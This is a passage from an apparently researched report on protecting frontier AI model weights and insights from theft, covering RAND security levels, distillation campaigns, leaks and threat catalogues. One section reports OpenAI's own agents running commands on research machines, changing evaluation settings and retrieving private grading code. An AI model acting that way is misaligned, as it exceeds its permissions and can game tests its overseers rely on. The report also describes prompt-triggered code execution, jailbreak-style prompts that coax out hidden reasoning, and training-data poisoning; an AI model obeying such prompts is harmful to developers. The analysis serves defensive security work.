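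The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk that deserved significant effort. But RAND's SL2 benchmark doesn't cover insiders, and RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer that stops at SL2 has followed good industry practice but has little protection against its own staff.

### The five AI-specific vectors

Three of the five AI-specific vectors are ways of running code on the developer's machines:

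- **Existing flaws in machine-learning software and hardware.** In January 2024, for example, researchers revealed a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which let one program read graphics-processor memory belonging to another. That memory might contain model weights.
- **Deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain.** Attackers replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, with a malicious package that took sensitive data from the computers it infected.
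- **Prompt-triggered code execution.** A user writes a prompt that makes the model produce and run harmful code, as in the MathGPT case.

The MathGPT attacker used a prompt to gain access to the application's environment variables, settings where programs often keep passwords and keys. Someone who found the right key there could then copy a weights file.

RAND's scores reflect its view that machine-learning software is unusually weak because companies develop it quickly and build on large amounts of unaudited code.

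| Attacker class | Existing flaws | Supply chain | Prompt-triggered code | Extraction | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| OC2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| OC3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| OC4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| OC5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

For a crime syndicate, the experts rated every route through the software at 4 and the routes through the model's answers at 1 and 2. They gave extraction and distillation only about an even chance of success, even for the most capable states.

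The experts' views on extraction ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible", so few of them may have agreed with its score. They did agree that there was substantial uncertainty about all five vectors, and RAND marked all five as likely to change quickly.

RAND tried to fill the gap with an analogy to COMP-128-1, an algorithm that authenticated early mobile phones. Attackers could work out its secret key by running the algorithm repeatedly. Its designers had tried to prevent this, whereas nobody designed current AI architectures to resist extraction. The analogy supports the idea that a system's answers can in principle leak its secrets, but it is little evidence that stealing weights this way is feasible, because a phone's key is tiny compared with terabytes of weights. RAND partly concedes this when it mentions the number of weights as an obstacle.

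The scores for distillation now look too low. RAND's 2024 panel would have given a crime syndicate, or a state in a standard operation, a 20–40% chance of success. Just Security reports that in February 2026 three leading American developers disclosed industrial-scale extraction attacks on their models, including the campaigns against Claude. The disclosures don't show how many attempts failed or how good the resulting models were, so they aren't enough to calculate a corrected score. But they make it hard to maintain that only a top-priority state operation would probably succeed at distillation.

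### Keeping people away from the file

RAND's protections for the file start from the observation that very few jobs require anyone to copy it. At SL2, the whole relevant development team may have access to the weights. At SL3, RAND suggests three limits on the number of people:

- 100 may run their own code on the weights in an environment that restricts how much data comes out.
- 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network.
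- 20 may make copies.

The experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the developer cut that number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. RAND proposed making each person's access less dangerous.

#### Restricted interfaces

From SL3 upwards, nobody may read the weight file directly. RAND offers three ways for staff to work without that access. They can use a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed, run any code they like on a machine with a strict limit on outgoing data, or work freely in a room with no network connection and no electronic devices going in or out.

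Reviewing functions is difficult because some that look harmless can leak the weights. A function may return only one weight, but a program can call it billions of times. If a function lets researchers define their own measure of the model's error, an engineer can choose measures that reveal the weights bit by bit.

RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) give full access to the weights, so they meet none of the three conditions. Under these restrictions, interpretability researchers, who often work to make models safer, would have to rebuild their tools or work in the isolated room.

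RAND's SL4 benchmark also calls for confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted until they are used. A sealed part of the processor holds the decryption key and runs only approved code, which can output only the model's response. This addresses a problem that ATLAS's entry on encryption leaves out, which is that a server has to decrypt a model to run it. The experts overwhelmingly supported the idea, though in 2024 the versions for graphics processors were immature and had no protection against physical attack.

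#### Watching insiders

At SL3, a developer checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to the weights every six months. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Staff also learn how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. This seems worthwhile, because a US Defense Department study cited by RAND found that colleagues had noticed something worrying in almost 40% of cases that ended in conviction.

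SL4 adds occasional integrity tests and monitoring modelled on the American programme for people who handle nuclear weapons. At SL5, nobody may be alone with the system, and senior staff and people who handle sensitive material get physical protection so they are harder to threaten.

The number of independent security layers rises too, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent if the developer's security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. The number is so high because a capable state may have a large stock of unknown software flaws and could use one on each layer.

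RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. It recommended developing a device like a hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box that banks and others use to hold cryptographic keys. The device would store the weights, run the model and have no way to release them. RAND knew of no such device at the time and pointed out that it would not prevent abuse of a legitimate API. Distillation would therefore remain possible even if the device worked perfectly.

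The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The size of the weights gives the defender another option, which is to make the connection too slow to steal them. Take a model of 2 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. On a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes

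1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes.

On a link limited to 1 megabit a second, it takes

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁶ = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days.

An intruder could finish the fast copy during a lunch break. The slow one gives the security team half a year to notice.

But a thief may not need all 2 terabytes. RAND warns that models still work fairly well when each weight is reduced to 4 bits. Many models also consist of "experts", parts that handle different inputs, so even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. If the original uses 16 bits per weight, a quarter of the weights at 4 bits each takes up 125 gigabytes. The table compares the two cases under RAND's example limits.

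| Rate of outgoing data | All 2 TB | 125 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 12 days |
| 50 GB a month (SL5, isolated network) | 3 years 4 months | 2½ months |
| 5% of the weights a year (SL4, all connections) | 20 years | 15 months |
| 1% of the weights a year (SL3, researchers' own code) | 100 years | 6 years 3 months |

SL5 is stricter than its figure makes it look. The figure is a limit on everything that leaves an isolated network, including disks and paper, and several people have to approve each transfer. SL5 also includes all the SL4 measures, so the hardware limit on network connections would still apply.

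RAND's examples for SL3 are less consistent with each other. It suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. If every account used its full quota, 600 gigabytes could leave in a year. That is 30% of a 2-terabyte model, far above the suggested 1%, and nearly five times the 125 gigabytes in the table. A single researcher could take very little, but an intruder who controlled many accounts could take far more.

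Rate limits caused what RAND calls a "heated debate". Some experts considered them an extremely useful defence that legitimate users would hardly notice. Others said they didn't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

They may have disagreed partly because they had different machines in mind. A research server that sends back charts and test scores could work under a very low limit. A public chatbot sends out far more data. A yearly limit of 5% of 2 terabytes is 100 gigabytes, or about 25 billion tokens of text, which a million customers each receiving 1,000 tokens a day would use up in 25 days. The developer could spread customers over several separately protected copies of the model, each with its own limit, but an attacker who broke into several copies could combine what they took. RAND wanted more research before anyone set the SL4 threshold.

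Such a limit would hardly hinder a distiller, since ten billion tokens of answers (about 40 gigabytes) would fit within the SL4 allowance.

### Measures against querying

RAND deals with the query route mainly under "oracle protection". In security, an oracle is a system that answers whatever questions an attacker chooses to put to it. The measures build up over three levels:

- **SL3:** a limit on how many answers each account can get per second, even if the customer opens several connections.
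- **SL4:** small random changes to the outputs, such as noise in the log-probabilities.
- **SL5:** a constant computing time, so that an attacker can't infer anything about the weights from how long an answer takes.

RAND says that taking all the weights at 100 tokens a second would probably take months. For plain text, this is a considerable underestimate. At four bytes a token, the rate is 400 bytes a second, so 2 terabytes would take nearly 160 years even if every byte of the answers revealed a byte of the weights. Answers that include probabilities carry more information and would shorten this time.

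The same limit is much weaker against distillation. One account would need a little over three years to collect ten billion tokens, but a hundred accounts could do it in 12 days.

RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore also includes monitoring. The developer looks for queries that seem to be part of a distillation or extraction attempt, blocks them and, in severe cases, suspends the account. RAND specifies that the system should add up each customer's activity over many small sessions, and also look at all customers together to catch an attack that uses many false identities. This monitoring is better suited to the campaigns against Claude than the limits on a "single source entity" in OWASP's 2025 list.

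The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives examples of queries that such a system would struggle to classify. Distillers may ask a model to show its reasoning on hard science problems, or to criticise and improve reasoning that they supply, but both requests also have innocent uses.

RAND said it was less confident in its AI-specific measures than in most of the others, and expected its advice on them to change rapidly. It left out some proposed defences because there was little evidence that they worked.

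### The 2026 sequel on algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same method to algorithmic insights, such as a new architecture, a better way to train a model or a way to run it more cheaply. They drew on 20 experts, 10 of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The five attacker classes and nine categories stayed the same, but the number of vectors rose to 44.

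The size of the weights file doesn't help protect insights, because an employee can explain an important idea in a few sentences at a party, and a visitor can photograph it on a whiteboard. Insights are also harder to guard than weights, which a developer can keep on a few secure servers, because they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories.

The make-up of the catalogue changed accordingly.

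| Group of categories | Weights (2024) | Insights (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| The four ordinary computer security categories | 15 | 10 |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 |
| **Total** | **38** | **44** |

Six of the vectors are new and apply only to insights. They include former employees, shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen in a café or on a train) and elicitation, in which a skilled questioner gets an employee to reveal something in conversation. The experts considered human intelligence the most serious category. They thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and former employees, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

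Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a vector only if it needed its own protective measures and security professionals could clearly tell it apart from the others. The count therefore reflects how many different defences a developer has to think about. A rise in the count doesn't measure a rise in risk, since a single vector may account for more thefts than ten others.

The list no longer includes distillation but still includes model extraction, probably because distillation imitates what a model does, which reveals little about how the developer built it, whereas the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. The AI-specific category also has two new vectors in which AI systems leak secrets from inside the company. In one, a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase reveals part of it to an employee who isn't cleared to see it. In the other, an attacker poisons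 a model's training data so that the model later gathers or sends out insights when triggered.

The sequel adds five insight security levels to the levels for weights. A developer needs suitable protection for the weights first, but the two levels don't have to match. For example, it might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights.

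The higher levels rely mainly on compartmentalisation, in which each person sees only the part of the work they need. This is likely to disrupt a research company more than guarding a file does, because researchers make progress partly by talking to one another. The strictest levels would restrict staff travel and communication and might require government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't argue that every company should go that far. They leave each developer to decide which insights are worth protecting and which are better published.

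## Recorded thefts and attempts

RAND's experts thought most attackers had a better chance of reaching the weights through software or staff than of copying a model through its answers. Yet most public information concerns copying through answers. By early December 2026, American developers and agencies had described distillation campaigns involving millions of queries, but nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of weights that a frontier developer keeps private. Other known cases include two leaked weights files, an intruder who read OpenAI's internal discussions, and a Google engineer who took designs for AI hardware and software.

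### Distillation

#### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported in February 2026 that others had tried to distil their models, as Lawfare recounts. OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that people at DeepSeek had reached its models through outside routing services that hid where the requests came from. Google described an attack that used about 100,000 queries to try to make Gemini write out its hidden reasoning.

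Anthropic gave the most detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, about 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek may still have gained a lot. Just Security reports that DeepSeek effectively used Claude as a reward model, having it grade answers instead of writing them. A student model attempts a problem several times, Claude scores the attempts, and training makes the student more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. A score is only a few tokens long, so the volume of text is a poor measure of how much the student learned.

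Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other providers who had seen the same customers. It said it had traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check these claims because Anthropic holds the logs. The three American companies also compete with the companies they accused, and Anthropic used its disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. Still, the whole story is unlikely to be a mistake, because three rivals reported similar conduct in the same month.

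The size of the campaigns is less certain than who ran them. According to Just Security, one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones, so Anthropic had to judge which exchanges to count. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours.

#### From the White House memo to a joint advisory

The US government took up the accusation on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The memo blamed mostly China-based actors. A State Department cable then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'*. Anthropic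 had named the same three companies in February.

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of those companies' development strategy.

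| Company | Period | American models it queried | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 listed models from the same four families | Training Kimi-K2 and Kimi-K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Improving its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | Improving M2 |
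| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models and several versions of GPT-5 | Improving Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Developing reasoning |

The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies gave no direct evidence of state direction, and that awareness is a much weaker claim than sponsorship. If the agencies are right, the attackers were companies with good engineers and plenty of money, perhaps closer to RAND's third class than to its fifth.

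#### How good the evidence is

The attribution section of the agencies' advisory lists models, dates and capabilities, but not the supporting records. SecureWorld notes that the agencies cite industry disclosures on the proxy networks. The advisory is therefore not fully independent of what Anthropic and others had already said, although it adds three companies to Anthropic's list.

Some of its details can't be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek published during 2025, but Sonnet 4.5 still falls outside the period they give.

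The list for Moonshot has smaller problems. It counts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, although the second is a nickname for the first. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. These problems cast little doubt on the central claim that large-scale distillation took place, but they suggest that readers shouldn't rely heavily on any single entry in the lists.

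DeepSeek had already denied part of the accusation. In exchanges with referees that *Nature* published alongside the R1 paper in September 2025, its researchers said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-generated text. The denial covers deliberate copying from OpenAI for the original R1, but not copying from Claude or the training of DeepSeek's later models.

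The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research or experiments, so it had not presented the figure as the full cost of development. The agencies' criticism applies more to people who quoted the figure without that qualification than to the report.

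It is also hard to decide what counts as theft. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) separates authorised from adversarial distillation, but both can use the same technique. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research method and object to its use in breach of the providers' terms. But some of the conduct they describe isn't obviously distillation. For example, they report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, as paying customers do. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that the American developers themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over their training material.

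#### The campaigns in ATLAS terms

The agencies mapped the campaigns to MITRE's techniques. The table takes the identifiers from ＠IT's *「中国AIがClaudeやGPTから数十億トークン抽出」 米当局が暴いた「知識蒸留」の実態* (2026) and compares each with MITRE's entry.

| What the companies did | ATLAS entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Bought access from "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that resell it below the official price | Acquire Infrastructure (AML.T0008) | Good, though its sub-technique AI Service Proxies is closer |
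| Sent coordinated queries through resellers and accounts with invented details | AI Model Inference API Access (AML.T0040) | Good for the queries; Establish Accounts covers the false registrations |
| Wrote prompts to make models spell out their hidden reasoning | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) and LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Good |
| Sent thousands to millions of queries per subject, over days to months | Collection (AML.TA0009), a whole tactic | Loose, because that tactic is mostly about gathering files and data from inside a system |
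| Checked whether the provider was deliberately giving them worse answers | Verify Attack (AML.T0042) | Fair |

Edwards (2026) says in *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* that the mapping extends to exfiltration. The natural entry for that last stage is Extract AI Model, MITRE's name for distillation.

To extract hidden reasoning, the attacker asked the model to imagine the reasoning that led to an answer and write it out step by step. The result may not match the original trace, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest that a plausible reconstruction is still useful for training a student model.

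SecureWorld lists four methods that the agencies could not place in ATLAS:

- getting round regional restrictions and subscription limits, for example by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers
- sending all requests through a central system that works with many models and providers
- automatically stripping out data that could identify the sender
- choosing the cheapest available path for each request

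These are signs of a well-run operation, as the agencies say. ATLAS already covers some of them: its entry for AI Service Proxies describes queries spread over many accounts and several cloud platforms. The bulk subscriptions and cheap routing are ways of saving money, so a catalogue of attacks might reasonably leave them out.

MiniMax switched its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, according to both Anthropic and SecureWorld's account of the advisory. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the switch to Moonshot, probably by mistake. The agencies' mapping describes a customer who keeps finding new ways to buy the same service. In ＠IT's account, no step involves entering a developer's network or accessing a weights file.

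### Leaks, intrusions and insiders

The known cases outside the query route are fewer, and the material taken differs greatly from one to the next.

| Case | Who took the material | Weights | Other secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Someone who obtained the files and posted them | Yes, in all four sizes | None known |
| Mistral, 2024 | An employee of a customer | Yes, a compressed copy of an older model | None known |
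| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | An outside intruder | None known | Details of designs, from staff discussions |
| Google, 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding, an engineer | None known | Designs for chips, networking and the software that runs them |
| OpenAI's research computers, 2026 | OpenAI's own AI agents | None known | Private code for grading evaluations |

#### Two leaked models

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but too many people already had the files for this to make much difference.

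The leak shows that an approval process gives little protection once many people hold a complete copy. It is much weaker evidence about break-ins, because Meta had handed out the weights itself. The model's size didn't prevent copying either, since the 65-billion-parameter version takes up 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, which is a long but ordinary download.

In late January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded "miqu", a 70-billion-parameter model, to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The model belonged to Mistral, a French developer, which had not offered it to researchers in general. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that the company had retrained from Meta's Llama 2, and said the leaked copy was quantised (compressed by storing each weight in fewer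 bits) and watermarked.

The Mistral leak is the closest thing on record to a confirmed theft of a closed model's weights. It was not the theft of a frontier model, because the copy was degraded and Mistral already considered the model out of date. The file leaked through a customer, a route RAND anticipated when it included customer premises among its five environments, so even perfect security on Mistral's own servers would not have prevented the loss.

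#### The breach at OpenAI

In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. *The New York Times* reported this in July 2024. According to its sources, the intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models.

OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the intrusion in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that no customer data had been stolen and that the intruder was a private individual without known ties to a foreign government. The stolen information fits the category of algorithmic insights in RAND's 2026 report, so a limit on large transfers would not have stopped the theft.

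#### Linwei Ding

Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The US Department of Justice said Ding copied material into the Notes application on a company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them, which helped Ding avoid detection. The uploads included thousands of pages describing Google's specialised AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

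Ding was meanwhile working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

The case is the best-documented insider theft from a leading AI developer, because prosecutors had to prove it in court. It supports RAND's view that guarding against insiders deserves serious effort. It doesn't show that an employee could copy a frontier model's weights, which are much larger than a set of PDF files and need to be opened by fewer people.

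#### OpenAI's own agents

*AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an intrusion by AI agents that the company itself was running. According to OpenAI, on 19 July 2026 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

A model can use grading code to get a high score, but a rival company would have little use for it. RAND also expects to find copies of weights on research machines, among other places, so an agent that can run commands there may need only a few more permissions to reach the weights, which are more valuable. RAND's five classes of attacker range from amateurs to states, and the developer's own model doesn't clearly fit any of them.

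#### Weaker leads

Two other reports contain too little evidence of model theft to count as cases. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes a break-in that was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which people look for flaws so that a company can fix them. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) cites CrowdStrike's finding that five China-linked groups were targeting AI and technology firms, but warns that it could not verify this against independent sources. An intrusion into a technology firm also may not involve a model.

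### What the security reviews found

The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, gives the fullest summary. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop crime syndicates and insiders. (Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them simply below it, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) has the same wording as Faisal.)

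The difference between "at" and "just below" SL3 could matter a good deal. Faisal takes the rating to mean that the companies can keep out criminals but not governments. That is right for a company at SL3, but one just below it might lack a single minor measure or some of the protections against its own staff. The published summaries don't show which.

The sources are unnamed, and a single number leaves out a lot of variation, such as that between a company's buildings and its software. The result is still plausible because many of the SL4 measures would slow research.

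The rating makes it less likely that strong defences explain the lack of known thefts. But none of this is evidence that a state has taken the weights. The review describes how hard a theft would be, and a poorly protected company may not have faced a serious attempt.

### Why the record favours one route

A provider has to log queries to bill for them. When it learns of a new warning sign, it can search old logs for campaigns it missed. Paganini lists several signs from the advisory, including use around the clock without the breaks a person would take, one account used from many network addresses, and new accounts that reach their maximum immediately. Each can have an innocent explanation, but the provider can observe all of them in its own systems.

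Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer finds out only if it notices the intruder, spots an unusual transfer or comes across the copy later. An employee with permission to open the file may not trigger any alarm. Google found Ding's main uploads only around the end of 2023, more than a year and a half after they began, and after learning that Ding had presented a startup to investors in Beijing.

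Which thefts are recorded also depends on whether anyone makes them public. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks are known because people who had the files posted them publicly, whereas a spy would keep them hidden. OpenAI kept quiet about its forum breach for over a year, until reporters found out. Disclosing a distillation campaign is less embarrassing because the targeted company can present itself as the victim of customers who broke its rules. Governments may also know of thefts that they keep secret.

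A small calculation shows how strong the combined effect could be. Suppose that there were 20 thefts by each route. Suppose also that victims detect 80% of the distillation campaigns and disclose half of those, but detect only 20% of the weight thefts and disclose a tenth of those. (All of these figures are invented.) Each distillation campaign then has a 40% chance of becoming public and each weight theft a 2% chance. The expected record would contain eight distillation campaigns. The chance that it contained no weight thefts at all would be

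(1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 0.67, or about two in three.

So an empty record is compatible with a fair number of thefts or with none, and the calculation doesn't show which is the case.

The lack of any known sale of a frontier model's weights is decent evidence that no crime syndicate has stolen them, but very weak evidence that no leading intelligence agency has. A criminal who had the weights would probably try to sell them or demand a ransom, and either would risk making the theft public. A government could run the model on its own computers for years without telling anyone.

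The record of distillation is also incomplete. The campaigns that providers describe involved false accounts, banned regions and very heavy use, all of which make a distiller easier to catch. A company in a permitted country that distilled a model slowly, under its own name, would look much like any other customer. Google said in February 2026 that it had seen frequent extraction attempts from researchers and from private companies worldwide, but the September advisory covers only Chinese firms.

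A provider's logs can show that someone collected millions of answers on programming, but not whether those answers were used to train a particular model or how much they improved it. Establishing that would take the distiller's training records or a distinctive trace of the teacher model in the student model's behaviour.

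## Why the lists concentrate on different routes

MITRE and OWASP described theft through queries in detail before the recent distillation campaigns, so the campaigns can't explain why the lists give it so much detail. In September 2020, Microsoft and MITRE were already describing how to copy a model through its answers. Most of what is known about the campaigns comes from company disclosures in 2026.

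Five other explanations are plausible. The lists grew out of different projects and have different readers, and the people who compiled them feared different harms, imagined different attackers and accepted different evidence. These explanations overlap a good deal. RAND, for example, wrote for frontier developers, worried about dangerous copies of models and had states in mind as attackers, so its catalogue alone can't show which of the three mattered most. The most useful evidence comes from entries that don't fit one of the explanations.

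### An addition to ATT&CK

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released with contributions from 11 other organisations in October 2020. If that origin explains its emphasis, ATLAS should cover what is new to machine learning in detail and everything else briefly.

The founders' statements fit this explanation well. The launch announcement, Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), called the protection of machine learning an information security problem and described attacks on these systems as "inherently different from traditional attacks on corporate networks". Microsoft and MITRE copied ATT&CK's layout so that security analysts wouldn't have to learn a second framework. Microsoft had also surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools. Analysts generally thought of attacks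 on machine learning as a problem for the future, so they needed persuading, and a matrix mostly about stolen passwords would have taught them little about those attacks.

Microsoft's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix* (2020), a draft from the month before, shows how the borrowing worked. It marked techniques specific to machine learning in orange and those taken directly from ATT&CK in white. The draft introduced the subject with a model behind an API, where an attacker can only send queries and observe the responses. The obvious way to copy such a model is to query it. Two of the nine kinds of attack in the introduction, "model stealing" and "model replication", copy a model's function, the first closely and the second more roughly. Ordinary software exploits and tampered hardware were listed together on a single line.

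*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) draws the boundary in much the same place. This taxonomy, written for the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning. It leaves more conventional attacks, including those on the platforms that AI systems run on, to "traditional cybersecurity taxonomies".

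The taxonomy classifies model extraction as an attack on privacy, next to attacks that reveal training data, because its field uses "privacy" where ordinary security would use "confidentiality". In its definition, the attacker tries to learn the architecture and parameters of a model trained by a cloud provider by submitting queries to it. The methods include solving for the weights algebraically, using machine learning to choose better queries, and measuring side channels such as a chip's electromagnetic emissions. An intruder who copied the model file would learn all of this and more, but the taxonomy doesn't cover that attack. A diagram of a model's life cycle appears to list cybersecurity and insider threats among the things it doesn't show.

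The two projects also share at least one contributor, Hyrum Anderson, who worked on the 2020 matrix at Microsoft and co-wrote the NIST taxonomy.

Parameter extraction doesn't fit this explanation well. Few attacks are more specific to machine learning, and NIST has a category for it, but ATLAS has no entry. A preference for realistic attacks doesn't explain the omission either, since Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of commercial models through OpenAI's public API.

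The founders also considered ordinary intrusion. Microsoft included the Clearview AI case in the draft, noted that the researcher had used no machine-learning techniques, and concluded that any protection for these systems should rest on good conventional security. Another early case in the draft involved reaching the original model by ordinary means. Microsoft's own red team used a valid account to find the target's model file and training data, then worked out offline which inputs would fool the model. ATLAS's current summary of that exercise mentions only exfiltrated data.

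MITRE has been slow to build on those cases. Microsoft mentioned lateral movement (spreading from one system to others inside a network) in the 2020 announcement. According to the dates in ATLAS, MITRE added Privilege Escalation and Credential Access as tactics in October 2023, Command and Control in April 2024, and Lateral Movement only in October 2025. ATLAS looks like a supplement to ATT&CK that MITRE is gradually expanding to cover what it used to leave to ATT&CK itself.

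ATLAS began as a supplement to ATT&CK, and that is still the best explanation for the routes it concentrates on, because it explains why the entries on intrusion in general are short, not only those on theft. Origin explains much less about OWASP's lists, which didn't begin as a supplement to ATT&CK.

RAND acknowledged that ATT&CK had influenced how it structured its attack vectors, and that ATLAS had played a similar role for AI. But its goals, mainly a closer focus on stolen weights, "differed sufficiently from these frameworks" that it decided against using them to organise the discussion.

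The lists concentrate on different routes partly because they are structured differently. ATLAS follows an attack through all its stages, from research on the victim to the final damage. RAND kept only the steps that directly help someone reach and take the weights, and most of those steps involve computers, buildings and people. But RAND chose that structure to suit its goal, so its emphasis still depends on why it had that goal.

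### Who holds the weights

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model without holding its weights can't have those weights stolen from it. If the lists differ because they are written for different readers, we would expect little coverage of weight theft in lists for application builders and a lot in lists for model developers.

OWASP says its LLM list is mainly for developers, data scientists and security experts who build applications and plug-ins with language models. RAND addresses companies that train frontier models and concentrates on measures they can take themselves. For example, it advises keeping weights encrypted on a special processor, which a travel agency whose chatbot runs on Claude could not do because it doesn't have the weights.

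The travel agency has little reason to worry about distillation either, since the model belongs to Anthropic. But a distiller could send queries through the chatbot and leave the agency to pay for them. OWASP's 2025 edition suits a reader in that position because it covers model theft in the same entry as runaway costs.

The October 2023 edition of the *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* gave the same description of its audience, but its entry on model theft included an intruder who copies models from a repository and a disgruntled employee who leaks them. The next edition dropped those scenarios, though its intended readers were much the same. The merger of Model Theft into Unbounded Consumption is a likelier cause than the intended audience.

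In 2023, OWASP's machine-learning list defined theft as access to a model's parameters, so OWASP has not always concentrated on queries. The definition fits the explanation based on readers, because companies that use older and simpler kinds of model often train their own and so have parameters to lose. But some of these companies also sell predictions through an API, and the list gave them no advice about limiting queries.

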